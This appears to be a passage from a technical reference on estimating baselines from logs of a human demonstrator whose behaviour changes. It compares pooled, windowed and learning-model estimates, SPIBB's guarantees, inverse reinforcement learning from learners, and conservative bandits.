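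Adding the episode number to the state fails because almost no states repeat. The 50 states become 50,000, and the added loss in the theorem of Simão and colleagues rises from about 22 to about 690. Collecting more data doesn't reduce this loss, because every new episode brings 50 new states. The robot's first working episode would be number 1,001, which isn't in the log, so the estimate would fall back on equal probabilities and the baseline would be random movement.

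Using the day instead of the episode gives 500 states and an added loss of about 69, but the robot would still start work on day 11. Time is useful as an input only if the model includes an assumption about how behaviour on different days is related.

The simplest assumption is that the operator's probability of choosing an action changes at a steady rate. Engineers then fit a line to all her choices in a state and take its value at the end of data collection as the estimate. If the assumption holds, this estimate has no lag, but its variance is four times that of the pooled average. The table gives the typical errors for the earlier example, in which her probability rises steadily by 0.3.

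| Estimate of her final probability | 1,000 visits | 40 visits |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Best window | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Straight line through all visits | 0.03 | 0.16 |

The fitted line does best when there is plenty of data and the probability changes linearly. But if the operator's probability rises from 0.6 to 0.9 over the first 200 visits and then stays there, as it might under a power law of practice, the line ends at about 0.95, which she never reached. A window of 177 visits gives the right value on average. A more flexible curve would follow her behaviour more closely than the line, but its estimate would be noisier at the end of the log, where it has data on only one side.

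Time since the last break is easier to handle because it repeats. If engineers divide each day into early, middle and late, the coarse model has 150 states, and each part of the day occurs ten times. The added loss is about 38. Engineers can also set the input to a sensible value for the robot, such as "early" if they want it to match a rested operator.

All these estimates can serve as baselines, but they are less suitable as denominators for importance weights, because probabilities specific to one period can make the weights very noisy, as in the earlier two-step example.

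### A test with seven simulated demonstrators

Hüyük and colleagues ran one of the few direct comparisons of these approaches. Their method, inverse contextual bandits, uses a record of a decision-maker's choices to infer how her priorities changed over time. A contextual bandit is a series of one-step decisions in which a choice doesn't affect the cases that come next. In their application, the decision-maker chooses which patient receives each donated liver. She scores each patient by weighting eight medical features, and patients with higher scores are more likely to be chosen.

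The researchers took the features from real US transplant records but simulated the decision-makers, so they knew the true choice probabilities. Each log contained 500 decisions. The correct weights were those that best predicted survival after a transplant, and the seven demonstrators approached them in different ways:

- The stationary demonstrator used the correct weights throughout.
- The sampling, optimistic and greedy demonstrators learned from the results of their own decisions. They respectively acted on a random draw from their current beliefs, gave extra credit to uncertain options, and relied on their best guess.
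- The stepping demonstrator weighted all features equally for the first half and then switched to the correct weights.
- The linear demonstrator moved steadily from equal weights to the correct ones.
- The regressing demonstrator reached the correct weights halfway through and then drifted back to equal weights.

The pooled method fitted one set of weights to the whole log. The interval methods fitted a separate set to each of five or ten equal stretches, or to each decision. The change-point method also produced five or ten segments, but selected the boundaries between them. The smooth method put a random-walk prior on the weights. The table shows the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and estimated choice probabilities, averaged over five runs, where 0 means a perfect match.

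| Method | Stationary | Sampling | Optimistic | Greedy | Stepping | Linear | Regressing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.024 | 0.025 | 0.022 | 0.022 | 0.064 | 0.027 | 0.025 |
| 5 equal intervals | 0.044 | 0.048 | 0.038 | 0.038 | 0.057 | 0.050 | 0.043 |
| 10 equal intervals | 0.085 | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.068 | 0.078 | 0.073 | 0.071 |
| One fit per decision | 0.417 | 0.354 | 0.441 | 0.441 | 0.361 | 0.365 | 0.393 |
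| 5 segments, estimated cuts | 0.065 | 0.070 | 0.059 | 0.058 | 0.057 | 0.060 | 0.055 |
| 10 segments, estimated cuts | 0.112 | 0.103 | 0.099 | 0.098 | 0.093 | 0.093 | 0.091 |
| Random-walk prior | 0.047 | 0.036 | 0.026 | 0.025 | 0.029 | 0.025 | 0.023 |

Pooling beat every interval and change-point method for six of the seven demonstrators, five of whom changed during the log. Hüyük and colleagues suggest that cutting the log leaves too little data for each fit and ignores the similarity between neighbouring segments. With five intervals, each fit estimates eight weights from 100 decisions. Cutting helped only with the stepping demonstrator, and only slightly. That comparison was somewhat unfair to the change-point method, which had to produce at least five segments although the demonstrator had only two phases.

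The random-walk prior cut the error for the stepping demonstrator by more than half. For the linear and regressing demonstrators, its advantage over pooling was only 0.002, and for the other four it did worse. (A further method, which models the demonstrator as a learner who updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, had the lowest error for five of the seven, and the next section discusses that approach.)

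The paper's main comparison favours the random-walk prior more clearly, because it measures error in the estimated weights instead of the choices. The prior had a lower error than pooling for all seven demonstrators, for example 0.150 against 0.262 for the stepping one. The two results are compatible because quite different weights can lead to nearly the same choices. A baseline has to reproduce a clinician's choices, so the table is the better guide here, though someone who wants to explain her priorities needs the weights.

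Dividing the log into intervals worked much better in a separate experiment with 2,500 decisions and two drastic changes. The simulated clinicians considered only waiting time in the first third of the log, only the MELD score in the second, and only waiting time again in the last. The average error in the weights was 1.158 with pooling, 0.591 with five equal intervals, 0.310 with five estimated segments and 0.308 with the random-walk prior, and the last two are too close to tell which method is better. These results fit the window formula, which gives shorter stretches when data are plentiful and changes are large.

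The simulations are limited as evidence about people because the simulated demonstrators chose by the same kind of formula that the methods fitted, and they didn't tire or remember their last few cases. In one check, Hüyük and colleagues squared three of the features in the true scores but didn't build this change into the methods. The random-walk prior still recovered the weights better than pooling for five demonstrators, but not for the stationary or sampling ones. The paper leaves decisions with several steps, like those of a robot operator, to future work.

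### What the method found in real transplant decisions

Hüyük and colleagues then applied the random-walk version to 2,500 real donor livers, sampled from US records covering 1995 to 2020. For each liver, they compared the patient who received it with two others on the waiting list. They measured a feature's importance as its share of the total size of all eight weights.

In 2000, creatinine (a measure of kidney function) and INR (a measure of how slowly the blood clots) were among the least important features. Both are part of the MELD score and gained importance after the US adopted it in 2002. Their importance fell somewhat towards the end of the decade, when more patients were receiving extra priority for conditions that the score doesn't capture. It rose again from 2015, when the network capped this extra priority. The method estimated these changes without any information about the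 dates.

This is good evidence that a smooth estimate can recover real changes in a rule, but weaker evidence about what the rule was at any given time. Waiting time was the main criterion before MELD, as the paper notes, but it isn't among the eight features, so the weights for the earliest years omit the most important input to the decision. Importance is also a share of a total, so one feature can appear to decline only because another has gained.

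The rise in the importance of bilirubin, the third blood test in the score, is harder to explain because it didn't begin until 2008, six years after MELD was introduced. Hüyük and colleagues suggest that bilirubin has less weight in the score and may have become relevant only as patients got sicker. That is plausible, but they also warn against running the method first and then looking for explanations of the trends it finds.

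### Propensity scores by calendar period

Epidemiologists segment data in a similar way when they compare treatments in medical records. A propensity score is the probability that a patient with given characteristics receives a treatment, so it is an estimated behaviour policy for one decision. When use of a new drug spreads over several years, researchers can estimate this score separately for each calendar period and compare patients only within periods.

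In an invented example, doctors give an ineffective drug to 20 per cent of 1,000 patients in one period and 80 per cent of another 1,000 in the next. Better nursing cuts mortality for all patients from 20 per cent in the first period to 10 per cent in the second. Over the whole log, 12 per cent of treated patients die and 18 per cent of untreated ones, so the drug appears to save lives, even though treated and untreated patients die at the same rate within each period.

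The earlier result that a pooled denominator is enough for one-step decisions doesn't apply here, because the consequences of the same treatment changed. Separate scores repair the comparison, but they need enough treated and untreated patients in every period. If 98 per cent of patients receive the drug in the last period, each untreated patient counts as 50, and a few unusual cases can decide the result.

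### What a shorter log costs the guarantee

A better estimate of the operator's current behaviour doesn't necessarily improve the guarantee. The added loss is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of episodes, so keeping only the last 100 of 1,000 multiplies it by about 3.2, from 22 to 70.

In the earlier example, where the operator's success rate rises evenly from 0.60 to 0.90, her average over the last 100 episodes is 0.015 below her final rate, while her average over the whole log is 0.15 below it. Using the shorter window therefore brings the baseline 0.135 closer to her final performance, but it adds 48 to the margin. A window shorter than the full log would give a better bound only if her return changed by more than 22 during collection, and returns in this task lie between 0 and 1. Because the full log always gives the best bound at this scale, engineers have to choose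 the window by its estimated error instead.

Using the log to choose the window adds very little loss by comparison. If engineers consider ten window lengths, they can divide the accepted chance of failure δ′ by ten so that the bound holds for all of them at once, which raises the added loss by less than 1 per cent. The guarantee then refers to the operator's average policy within the chosen window. The comparison between the new policy and the estimate remains unproved, as in the earlier derivation for the whole log.

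A short log also leaves less room for improvement. In the earlier example, the operator chose four actions 60, 35, 4 and 1 times in the same state. If her last 100 episodes contain a tenth of those visits, no action reaches SPIBB's threshold of 7 samples, so the new policy has to copy the baseline in that state, which may be safe but brings no improvement.

### A recent baseline with a full-log model

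One compromise is to estimate the baseline from recent episodes and the environment from all of them, since a model of the environment can use early and late data together. However, Laroche and colleagues' proof for SPIBB doesn't cover this combination, because of how the proof handles rare actions.

1. The proof replaces each well-sampled action with a longer manoeuvre. The robot takes the action and then follows the baseline through any rarely sampled actions, until the baseline next picks a well-sampled one.
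2. The log contains at least N_∧ examples of every such manoeuvre, because each time the demonstrator took the first action, the log also shows where she ended up.
3. The model's errors are therefore limited for every policy that copies the baseline's rare actions. This includes both the new policy and the baseline itself, so the proof can compare them.

According to a footnote in the proof, the baseline must have generated the log, so that the manoeuvres in the data are the same as those in the proof. If the baseline is estimated from the last 100 episodes, the early data show manoeuvres that followed the operator's old habits.

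For example, suppose she makes 100 fast approaches and the can tips over in ten of them. She nudges it upright six times, all early in the log, and regrasps it four times, all late. Both counts are below the threshold of 7. Regrasping works half the time on average, but by luck it worked all four times. With the recent baseline, which always regrasps, the model predicts that she always recovers from a tipped can, and it overestimates the success rate of fast approaches by 0.05. An algorithm could switch to fast approaches because of four lucky samples. With the pooled baseline, which regrasps 40 per cent of the time, the same luck raises the estimate by only 0.02, and the proof can treat the outcome as an average over 100 complete manoeuvres.

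The proof seems to require only that the baseline's probabilities for rare actions stay fixed, a narrower condition than the footnote suggests, though the paper does not claim this. The manoeuvres depend only on those probabilities, so while they stay fixed, the operator can change how she chooses among well-sampled actions without making the early and late manoeuvres inconsistent. An intermediate result in the proof also compares the new policy with every policy that has the same rare-action probabilities, which would include the operator's policy on day ten as well as on day one. SPIBB's guarantee would then cover her latest behaviour even without a window, though it would still need an allowance for a demonstrator who reacts to earlier results.

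Engineers need to know whether the operator's rare actions changed, not how often she recently chose common ones, which is what windows estimate best. A window provides little evidence about rare actions. Suppose an action occurs six times in 1,000 visits. A window of 177 visits contains about one of those occurrences on average, and if it contains none, the estimated baseline never takes the action. Comparing the two halves of the log isn't much better. If her rate of taking the action halved midway through, the expected split would be four to two, which could easily arise by chance even if she hadn't changed.

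## Can the change be modelled instead of averaged or discarded?

A window discards the operator's early episodes, and a pooled estimate weights them the same as her latest ones. Engineers can instead assume a rule for how she learns, fit it to all her episodes, and use it to predict her behaviour at the end of data collection. The calculations about the operator are again illustrations made for this reference.

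The demonstrator rarely has to deal with a tipped can. Suppose she keeps a running estimate of how well each way of recovering it works, starting at 0.5. After every attempt, she moves the estimate for the method she used a fraction η of the way towards the result, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Her odds of regrasping rather than nudging are exp(3 × (regrasp estimate − nudge estimate)). In six attempts, she regrasps four times and always succeeds, and nudges twice and always fails. With η = 0.3, her estimates are 0.88 for regrasping and 0.25 for nudging, so her probability of regrasping next time is 0.87 under this model. Six attempts are too few to estimate this probability from a window of recent data, but engineers could estimate η from the thousands of choices she makes in other situations.

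### Two successive policies can reveal the reward

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour, and it usually assumes that the demonstrator is already an expert. Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from a Learner*, replaced the expert with an agent that is still improving. They assume that it makes soft policy improvements, which means that its next policy is

π₂(a|x) ∝ exp( Q(x,a)/α )

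where Q(x,a) is the return from taking action a and then following the old policy π₁, including a bonus for acting randomly, and α sets the size of that bonus. An observer can work backwards from this:

1. Take logarithms. α ln π₂(a|x) equals Q(x,a) plus a term that depends only on the state.
2. Subtract the future. Q is the immediate reward plus what π₁ earns afterwards, so removing the second part leaves

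   r̄(x,a) = α ln π₂(a|x) + αγ · E[ KL( π₁(·|x′) ‖ π₂(·|x′) ) ]

   where x′ is the next state and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the agent's choices there have moved.
3. Compare r̄ with the true reward. They differ only by a term of the form f(x) − γE[f(x′)], which doesn't change the optimal policy.

The observer needs the old policy as well as the new one because of the second term. Suppose the operator avoids fast approaches on day two because they tip cans over and she was bad at recovering tipped cans on day one. The first term alone would make fast approaches look inherently bad. If she has also changed how she recovers cans, the divergence between her old and new policies after a fast approach is large, and the second term corrects for her earlier clumsiness.

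Jacq and colleagues recovered a reward from a learner's two policies in a small grid world. The policies scored −19.7 and 0.72, and an agent trained on the recovered reward scored 5.68, the maximum. In that test, the observer had the exact policies. In a harder test, the observer saw only 1,000 sampled actions per policy, and some learners used methods other than the assumed one.

| Learner's method | Learner's best score | Score with recovered reward |
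|---|---|---|
| Soft policy iteration (as assumed) | 4.18 | 4.68 |
| Soft value iteration | 3.59 | 4.73 |
| Q-learning | 3.99 | 3.65 |
| Random steps towards the optimum | 1.76 | 3.95 |

The observer also assumed α = 0.7, while the two soft methods used 0.3. The formula for r̄ is proportional to α, so this error only rescales the reward.

In safe policy improvement, the log already contains rewards, so engineers would mostly want to infer the operator's changing policies from the reward rather than the reward from the policies. Given the reward and the learning rule, each policy follows from the one before, which leaves few unknowns to estimate. Jacq and colleagues didn't test this use. Recovering the reward could still help if the operator cares about something the logged rewards don't measure, such as avoiding wrist strain.

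### Learners who follow a gradient

People make mistakes while they learn, so their policies may not improve at every step. Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, therefore assume only that the learner changes her policy in the direction that would raise her return fastest. She may overshoot and do worse. If θ_t holds the parameters of her policy, the update is

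θ_(t+1) = θ_t + η_t · ∇ψ(θ_t) · ω

where η_t is her learning rate, ω holds the weights of known reward features, and the matrix ∇ψ describes how the expected total of each feature responds to a change in θ. Each observed update gives a set of linear equations for ω, which the observer solves by least squares.

The error bound has one part that shrinks with the number of updates and one that shrinks only with the number of episodes per policy. The second part had no visible effect in the grid-world experiment, but it could matter for an operator who adjusts after every can, because she produces one episode per policy.

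The full algorithm, LOGEL, works from recorded episodes alone. It fits a policy to each batch, then alternates between estimating the learning rates and the reward weights. It recovered the reward weights of four kinds of simulated learner, while the method of Jacq and colleagues failed on the one that followed the gradient. LOGEL also found a good reward for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot on which the earlier method had failed. This comparison doesn't show which learning rule was better, because Ramponi and colleagues gave LOGEL suitable features (distance covered and effort), while the earlier method had to learn its reward with a neural network.

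Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, also use recorded episodes alone. They no longer require the reward to be a weighted sum of known features, but they assume a small learning rate that the observer knows, which LOGEL had estimated. Their method clones one policy from each bundle of B consecutive episodes, so it contains a window. With high probability, the average squared distance between the cloned policy and the learner's policy at the start of the bundle is at most

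4γ(B − 1)ε/(1 − γ) + 4 ln(|Π|/δ)/(BT) + 2ε²(B − 1)²

where ε limits how much her action probabilities change from one episode to the next, T is the number of steps per episode and |Π| the number of candidate policies. The middle term is noise and the other two are lag, as with other windows.

The experiment used B = 15 and γ = 0.999, which makes the first term about 56,000ε. Since the squared distance can't exceed 1, the bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.000018. At that rate, the agent's probabilities could change by at most 9 percentage points over all 5,000 episodes, and they almost certainly change more than that when an agent is learning a task. The proof also assumes that the policies in a bundle are independent, although a learner's next policy depends on the previous one.

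The method worked much better than the bound suggests. On a 7 × 7 grid, a policy trained on the recovered reward scored 57.8, compared with 57.5 for the original agent. The score fell to 46.9 when the cloned network had 32 hidden units instead of the agent's 16, and nobody knows what the equivalent of the number of hidden units would be for a person.

### Learning the learning rule from organ offers

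Chan, Curth and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inverse Online Learning*, estimate the learning rule itself from the data. Their model describes a series of yes-or-no decisions, each with a recorded outcome:

1. A neural network combines the previous memory with the last case, decision and outcome to produce a new memory, which is a random vector.
2. A second network turns the memory into one weight for each feature of a case.
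3. The weighted sum of the current case's features is the benefit that the decision-maker expects from saying yes, and a logistic curve turns it into a probability.

The first network doesn't receive the current case, so the memory can hold only a general way of judging cases. The updates don't have to be sensible, so the model can represent someone who overreacts to a recent death, for example. But it assumes that the log contains everything the decision-maker knew and that she always prefers the option she believes is better, which rules out deliberate experiments.

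Chan and colleagues applied the model to US transplant centres' decisions to accept or refuse a donor liver for a patient. The data didn't identify individual clinicians. The MELD score was the main consideration when it was introduced in 2002, but its weight later declined. The model shifted further towards accepting the next offer after a refusal with a bad outcome than after a refusal with a good one.

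On held-out decisions, the model's AUROC was 0.824. A deep network that cloned one fixed policy reached 0.803 and a linear one 0.798. All the competing methods assumed a fixed policy, so some or all of the gain may come simply from letting the policy change. A windowed or time-indexed clone would have been a better test of the memory. AUROC also measures only how well a model ranks offers. Halving every predicted probability would leave AUROC unchanged but double any importance weights that divide by those probabilities.

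A Bayesian learner model did best in most of Hüyük and colleagues' simulations, but it assumes one particular way of updating beliefs. Chan and colleagues' more flexible model needs less prior knowledge but a lot of data, and they warn that it gives only one plausible explanation of the behaviour.

### Should engineers copy the latest action or average them all?

In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can prove about a learner's rewards from her actions alone. The answer depends on which of two assumptions about the learner is true.

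The first assumption concerns her regret, which is the reward she would have earned by always taking the best action minus the reward she actually earned. She is a no-regret learner if her average regret per decision tends to zero as she makes more decisions. For example, if her total regret after T decisions is √T, her average regret is about 0.03 after 1,000 decisions.

With such a learner, the observer need only keep copying her latest action. If there is only one state, the observer makes each of her choices one decision later than she did. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the observer's total loss is therefore at most her regret plus 1 for the first guess. The paper extends this to several states by copying her latest action in each, and allows a loss of 1 per state for first guesses. That extension seems to need a further condition, which the paper doesn't give. If a first guess knocks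 the can off the table, the robot may earn nothing for the rest of the task and so lose far more than 1.

This result covers an observer who keeps updating. Engineers who must settle on one action at the end can't rely on the demonstrator's last one, because a no-regret learner may still occasionally try something odd. Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead prove a bound for her most common action, which is larger by a factor equal to the number of actions. With 4 actions and a regret of √T after T = 1,000 decisions, choosing her most common action loses at most 0.13 per decision. Picking one of her past actions at random, which is the pooled estimate, loses about 0.03 on average.

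The demonstrator's reward values can't always be recovered from the log. Suppose she uses the fast approach every time. Her regret is zero if the fast approach is worth 1 and the slow one 0, and also if both are worth 0.5. The log is the same in both cases, so any estimate of either value is wrong by at least 0.25 in one of them, however long she continues.

The second assumption is that she is a noisy learner. She chooses action a with probability proportional to exp(β × her current estimate of its reward), where β is fixed and known to the observer, and her estimates converge on the true rewards. Even after they converge, she chooses worse actions at a rate that depends on how much worse they are, so the observer can infer her values from her mistakes. With β = 3 and two approaches worth 0.9 and 0.6, she ends up choosing the worse one 29 per cent of the time. An observer who copied her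 latest action would make that mistake just as often, but one who used the frequencies could recover the difference in value, since ln(0.71/0.29)/3 = 0.3.

Those frequencies can come from the whole log. If she chose at random for her first 100 decisions and in the way just described for the next 900, the pooled frequencies give a difference of 0.27 instead of 0.30. The general proof splits the error in the frequencies into two parts:

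- The counts differ from her average policy by chance. A martingale inequality, the same tool as in the earlier derivation for a changing demonstrator, limits this part.
- Her average policy differs from her eventual one because she was still learning. This part is at most β/2 times the average error in her reward estimates.

With 4 actions, β = 3, a 5 per cent chance of failure and a total learning error of √T, these parts are 0.15 and 0.05 after 1,000 decisions. If her learning error falls smoothly, keeping only the last 500 decisions changes them to 0.21 and 0.03. The total rises from 0.20 to 0.24, so the bound is tighter with the early data included.

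The table gives the paper's results. Matching her noisy policy means reproducing the probabilities of all her actions, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence.

| Learner | Finding good actions | Matching her noisy policy | Recovering reward values |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-regret, one state | Proved | Impossible | Impossible |
| No-regret, several states | Proved, according to the paper | Impossible | Impossible |
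| Noisy, one state | Open | Open | Proved |
| Noisy, several states | Open | Open | Proved |

The open cases are conjectures about how fast the error falls. For one state, the last column already implies a weaker result about choosing good actions, because the action that is best under slightly wrong rewards falls short of the truly best action by at most twice the largest error in those rewards.

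The proved bounds are of little use for rare actions. The proof converts an error in frequencies into an error in rewards by multiplying it by 2/(κβ), where κ is the smallest action probability. If κ is 0.01, the error of 0.20 becomes 13, although no reward exceeds 1. With several states, the bound also gives less weight to errors in rarely visited ones.

So engineers can infer a learner's values well from the same early episodes, or hardly at all, depending on the kind of learner. They can't tell from a finite log which kind produced it, because both definitions describe long-run behaviour. An operator who tires every afternoon may fit neither definition.

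### Slow drift and sudden lapses

Behavioural neuroscientists often model changing choices without assuming that the subject is learning anything. PsyTrack, which Roy, Bak and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting the dynamics of behavior in sensory decision-making experiments*, applied to mice, rats and humans, is a logistic regression whose weights drift:

P(right on trial t) = 1/(1 + exp(−w_t · x_t))

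The inputs x_t describe what might influence the choice, and the weights w_t have the random-walk prior described earlier. In *Strategically managing learning during perceptual decision making*, for example, the inputs were the current stimulus, the previous choice and the previous correct answer. PsyTrack estimates separate rates of weight change between trials and between sessions. For our operator, this would let the model fit a large overnight recovery without making every estimate within a day noisier.

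Such weights can reveal changes that an overall success rate hides. *Auditory perceptual maps in humans and mice share common structures* compared the first and last parts of training in a sound-discrimination task. In 11 mice, the weight of the rewarded sound feature rose (p < 0.001), while side bias and the habit of repeating the last choice became less important (p = 0.001 and 0.003). In 152 people, the weight of the rewarded feature also rose (p = 0.004), but bias and habit had little influence from the start. The mice therefore came closer to acting on the current state alone as they trained. This violates both parts of the fixed-policy assumption, because their policy changed over time and depended on past choices.

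A model of slow drift is poorly suited to someone whose attention comes and goes. A GLM-HMM instead assumes a few hidden states, such as engaged and disengaged, each with its own regression weights, and a probability of switching between them after every trial. Suppose the operator closes the gripper with probability 0.9 when engaged and 0.5 when disengaged, and is engaged for three quarters of the log, so that her overall probability of closing it is 0.8. If she leaves it open three times in a row without switching states, the probability that she is engaged drops from 75 to about 2 per cent. A drift model that averages over hundreds of choices would miss a lapse this short.

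Lapses bias evaluation in the same way as slow drift. If each state lasts for a whole ten-step episode, importance weights based on the pooled probability make the estimate 2.4 times too high for a policy that always closes the gripper. If an operator instead improves steadily, a two-state model would wrongly represent her as two fixed operators, a "beginner" and an "expert".

Engineers can check whether an operator responds to results before assuming that she learns from them. *Tracking subjects' strategies in behavioural choice experiments at trial resolution* estimates, trial by trial, how likely a subject is to repeat a choice after success and to change it after failure. Humans, other primates and rats used these two strategies independently. The single η in the tipped-can example could not represent this independence, because it makes the operator respond equally to success and failure.

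### What happens if the learning model is wrong?

None of these models comes with a guarantee of safe policy improvement. The theorem of Simão and colleagues requires an estimated baseline whose performance approaches the demonstrator's as the log grows. A model of the demonstrator's learning provides one only if its assumptions are true. If they are false, more episodes reduce the noise in its parameters but not the error caused by those assumptions.

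In the tipped-can example, suppose η is 0.3 in common situations but 0.05 in rare ones, where the operator draws conclusions more cautiously. Her true probability of regrasping is then 0.60, while the model predicts 0.87. Her record of four regrasps in six visits gives 0.67, which is closer even though it doesn't account for learning.

Fatigue causes a different mistake. In the earlier example, tiredness reduced the operator's probability of closing the gripper from 0.60 to 0.54. If the choice ends the episode, Jacq and colleagues' formula gives closing an advantage of 0.41α when she is fresh and 0.16α when she is tired. An observer who assumes every change is an improvement would conclude that she had overrated closing the gripper.

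This kind of inference can fail badly. On the simulated robot Hopper, the reward that Jacq and colleagues recovered led to a score of −0.99, on a scale where the learner's first observed policy scores 0 and its last scores 1. Copying the last policy would have scored about 1. They suggest that the robot fell so often early on that lying on the ground looked rewarding, but they didn't test this. On the other three simulated robots, their method did much better than copying, scoring between 1.40 and 1.54.

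A window's lag is more predictable, because it can't exceed the amount by which the operator changed within the window, whatever caused the change. Engineers can use the earlier next-day prediction test to choose between a learning model and a window, but the result will mostly reflect common states, where windows already work well. The model would be most valuable for rare actions, but SPIBB copies the estimated baseline for those actions, so any error in the model would pass directly into the new policy.

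## Which version of the demonstrator should a new policy be required to match?

Windows and learning models estimate how an operator behaved at a given time, but the right time to compare the new policy with depends on what would happen if nobody deployed it. A warehouse might keep its experienced operator, give her more breaks, or hire beginners, and the new policy would have to match a different standard in each case. The numbers about the operator are again illustrations made for this reference, not published results.

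### Four possible references

A success counts as a return of 1 and a failure as 0, without discounting. Suppose the operator's success rate at the start of the day rises by 0.02 a day, from 0.72 on day one to 0.90 on day ten, and her rate then falls evenly by 0.20 over each day's 100 cans. Her supervisor changes the instructions after day five.

| Reference | Episodes | Success rate | Gap to the average |
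|---|---|---|---|
| Average over collection | All 1,000 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Most recent behaviour | Last 20 on day ten | 0.72 | 0.01 |
| Rested and practised | First 20 on day ten | 0.88 | 0.17 |
| Current protocol | Days six to ten | 0.76 | 0.05 |

A pooled estimate converges on the average, which uses every episode. The average also makes sense as the standard if the robot would replace a workforce with high turnover. An employer whose operators leave after a few weeks always has people at every stage of the learning curve, so it gets roughly the average performance over that curve. For one operator who stays, the average is hard to defend because it depends on when the team stopped recording, and after five days it would have been 0.66. A developer could also lower the standard by adding beginners' episodes to the log.

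If the operator would otherwise do the job tomorrow, her most recent behaviour seems the natural choice, but it should be measured over whole sessions. Her latest episodes are the best guide to her skill because she keeps what she has learned, but they can also reflect fatigue, which disappears overnight. On day ten, her success rate falls from 0.90 in the morning to 0.70 in the evening. A window over the last 20 cans gives 0.72, and a robot that only matched this would do clearly worse than her average of 0.80 for the day. Even a window of whole sessions may reflect whatever was unusual about the end of the project, such as a hurry to finish.

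One argument for requiring the policy to match the rested and practised operator is that a robot doesn't need to reproduce human fatigue. Shorter shifts may also be a cheap alternative to the robot, since they would keep her success rate closer to 0.88. In medicine, patients could reasonably object to a standard based on clinicians at the end of a long shift. But no operator stays rested all day. A robot with a success rate of 0.82 would fail a requirement to come within 0.05 of 0.88, although it would beat her daily average. The team could also divide the work. On day ten she stays above 0.82 for about the first 40 cans. If she handled those and the robot handled the other 60, the average would be about 0.84, higher than either achieves alone.

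The current protocol matters most when the old behaviour is no longer acceptable. A new rule for allocating livers would replace today's rule, no matter how many of the logged decisions date from before 2002. Returns may not show that a behaviour is unacceptable. In the waste-sorting task described earlier, a policy could match the operators' return and still collide with people if the logged reward counted only sorted items. However, the first episodes under a new protocol may be poor because people are still adapting to it. Official guidance can also differ from what people do, as the slow response to the NICE-SUGAR trial showed.

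A standard can combine the four references. For an operator who would otherwise keep her job, a sensible standard is her performance under the current protocol, after most of her practice, measured over whole sessions. In the example, the last two days meet these conditions, and her performance on those days is 0.79.

### Restating the promise

Let ρ̄ be the operator's average return over the log and ρ_ref the return of the chosen reference. Then

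ρ(π_new) − ρ_ref = [ρ(π_new) − ρ̄] − [ρ_ref − ρ̄]

If the new policy is at most ζ below the average with probability at least 1 − δ, it follows that

P( ρ(π_new) ≥ ρ_ref − (ζ + g) ) ≥ 1 − δ, where g = ρ_ref − ρ̄

Simão and colleagues use a similar split, but with the error in the estimated baseline in place of the gap g. Here ζ must already include that error. The restatement also doesn't provide the missing proof that the new policy is safe relative to a baseline estimated from a changing demonstrator.

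With ζ = 0.05, the new policy may perform 0.05 below the average operator, which permits it to be 0.13 below the operator of the last two days and 0.22 below the rested one. The permitted shortfall is less than 0.05 for a reference that performs worse than the average.

A team can also start from the margin it will accept. To stay within 0.05 of performance over the last two days, where g is 0.08, it needs ζ = 0.05 − 0.08 = −0.03, so the new policy must beat the average by 0.03. SPIBB's formula allows a negative ζ in principle, but not with logs of realistic size, so the team would need another evaluation method to show that the policy meets this requirement.

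### Estimating the gap from logged returns

The gap is the difference between two average returns, so engineers can calculate it from the log without fitting a policy. To find it for the last two days, they subtract the average of all 1,000 returns from the average of the 200 returns from those days.

Hoeffding's inequality limits the sampling error. If returns lie in [0,1], the chance that the mean of n returns falls short of the true average by ε or more is at most exp(−2nε²). Setting this to 0.05 with n = 200 gives

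ε = sqrt( ln(20) / 400 ) ≈ 0.09

The margin of error for the gap itself is about 0.08, because the same 200 episodes also count towards the overall average and part of their error cancels. The team has to add this margin to the observed gap, since the operator may have been better than her sample average. If the observed gap is 0.08, the true gap could be as large as 0.16. With ζ = 0.05, the team can promise only that the new policy is at most about 0.21 below her recent performance, and the accepted chance of failure rises by 0.05.

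The inequality holds if the returns are independent. It also holds under the weaker martingale condition from the earlier derivation, which requires each episode's expected return, given the past, to equal that of the policy she uses in it. The result then describes her average performance over those 200 episodes, even if she changed during them.

The calculation applies only if the team chooses the window before looking at the returns, rather than picking the worst stretch afterward, and doesn't delete failures. Dividing the accepted chance of error among ten candidate windows, as before, raises the margin for a mean to about 0.12. For 158 successes in 200 attempts, an exact binomial limit would be only about 0.05 above the mean, but it assumes that the attempts are independent and all have the same success rate.

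Even 0.09 is much smaller than the added loss of about 22 from estimating the baseline in the coarse model. But a mean return doesn't determine which probabilities SPIBB should copy for rare actions. The policy that SPIBB copies and the performance that the new policy must match can therefore come from different parts of the log.

If the team can safely run the new policy, it can avoid ζ. With 200 episodes by the robot and 200 by the operator, the difference between the two means has a one-sided margin of about 0.12. If the trial could harm someone, the team needs to limit losses while it runs, which is the purpose of conservative exploration.

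### Conservative exploration and its fixed baseline

In *Conservative Bandits*, Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016) studied a learner that repeatedly chooses between a default option with expected reward μ₀ and K alternatives with unknown expected rewards. Their fictional example is a company that wants to try new web pages but can't afford to lose more than 10 per cent of its revenue at any time. As in the conservative exploration described earlier, the learner's total expected reward must stay at or above a floor, which here is (1 − α)μ₀t after t rounds. The surplus above this floor is the learner's budget.

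Their algorithm, Conservative UCB, takes three steps in each round:

1. It finds the option whose reward could plausibly be highest.
2. It calculates how low the budget could plausibly fall if it chose that option.
3. It chooses the option if the budget would stay at zero or above, and otherwise plays the default.

A default round adds αμ₀ to the budget. An untested option might yield no reward, which would reduce the budget by (1 − α)μ₀. With α = 0.1, the learner therefore needs nine default rounds to offset one such trial.

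Wu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner stays above the floor in every round. Staying above it adds regret of order KL/(αμ₀), where L grows logarithmically with the number of rounds, and no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. If μ₀ is unknown, the algorithm can estimate it while running without changing the order of the regret.

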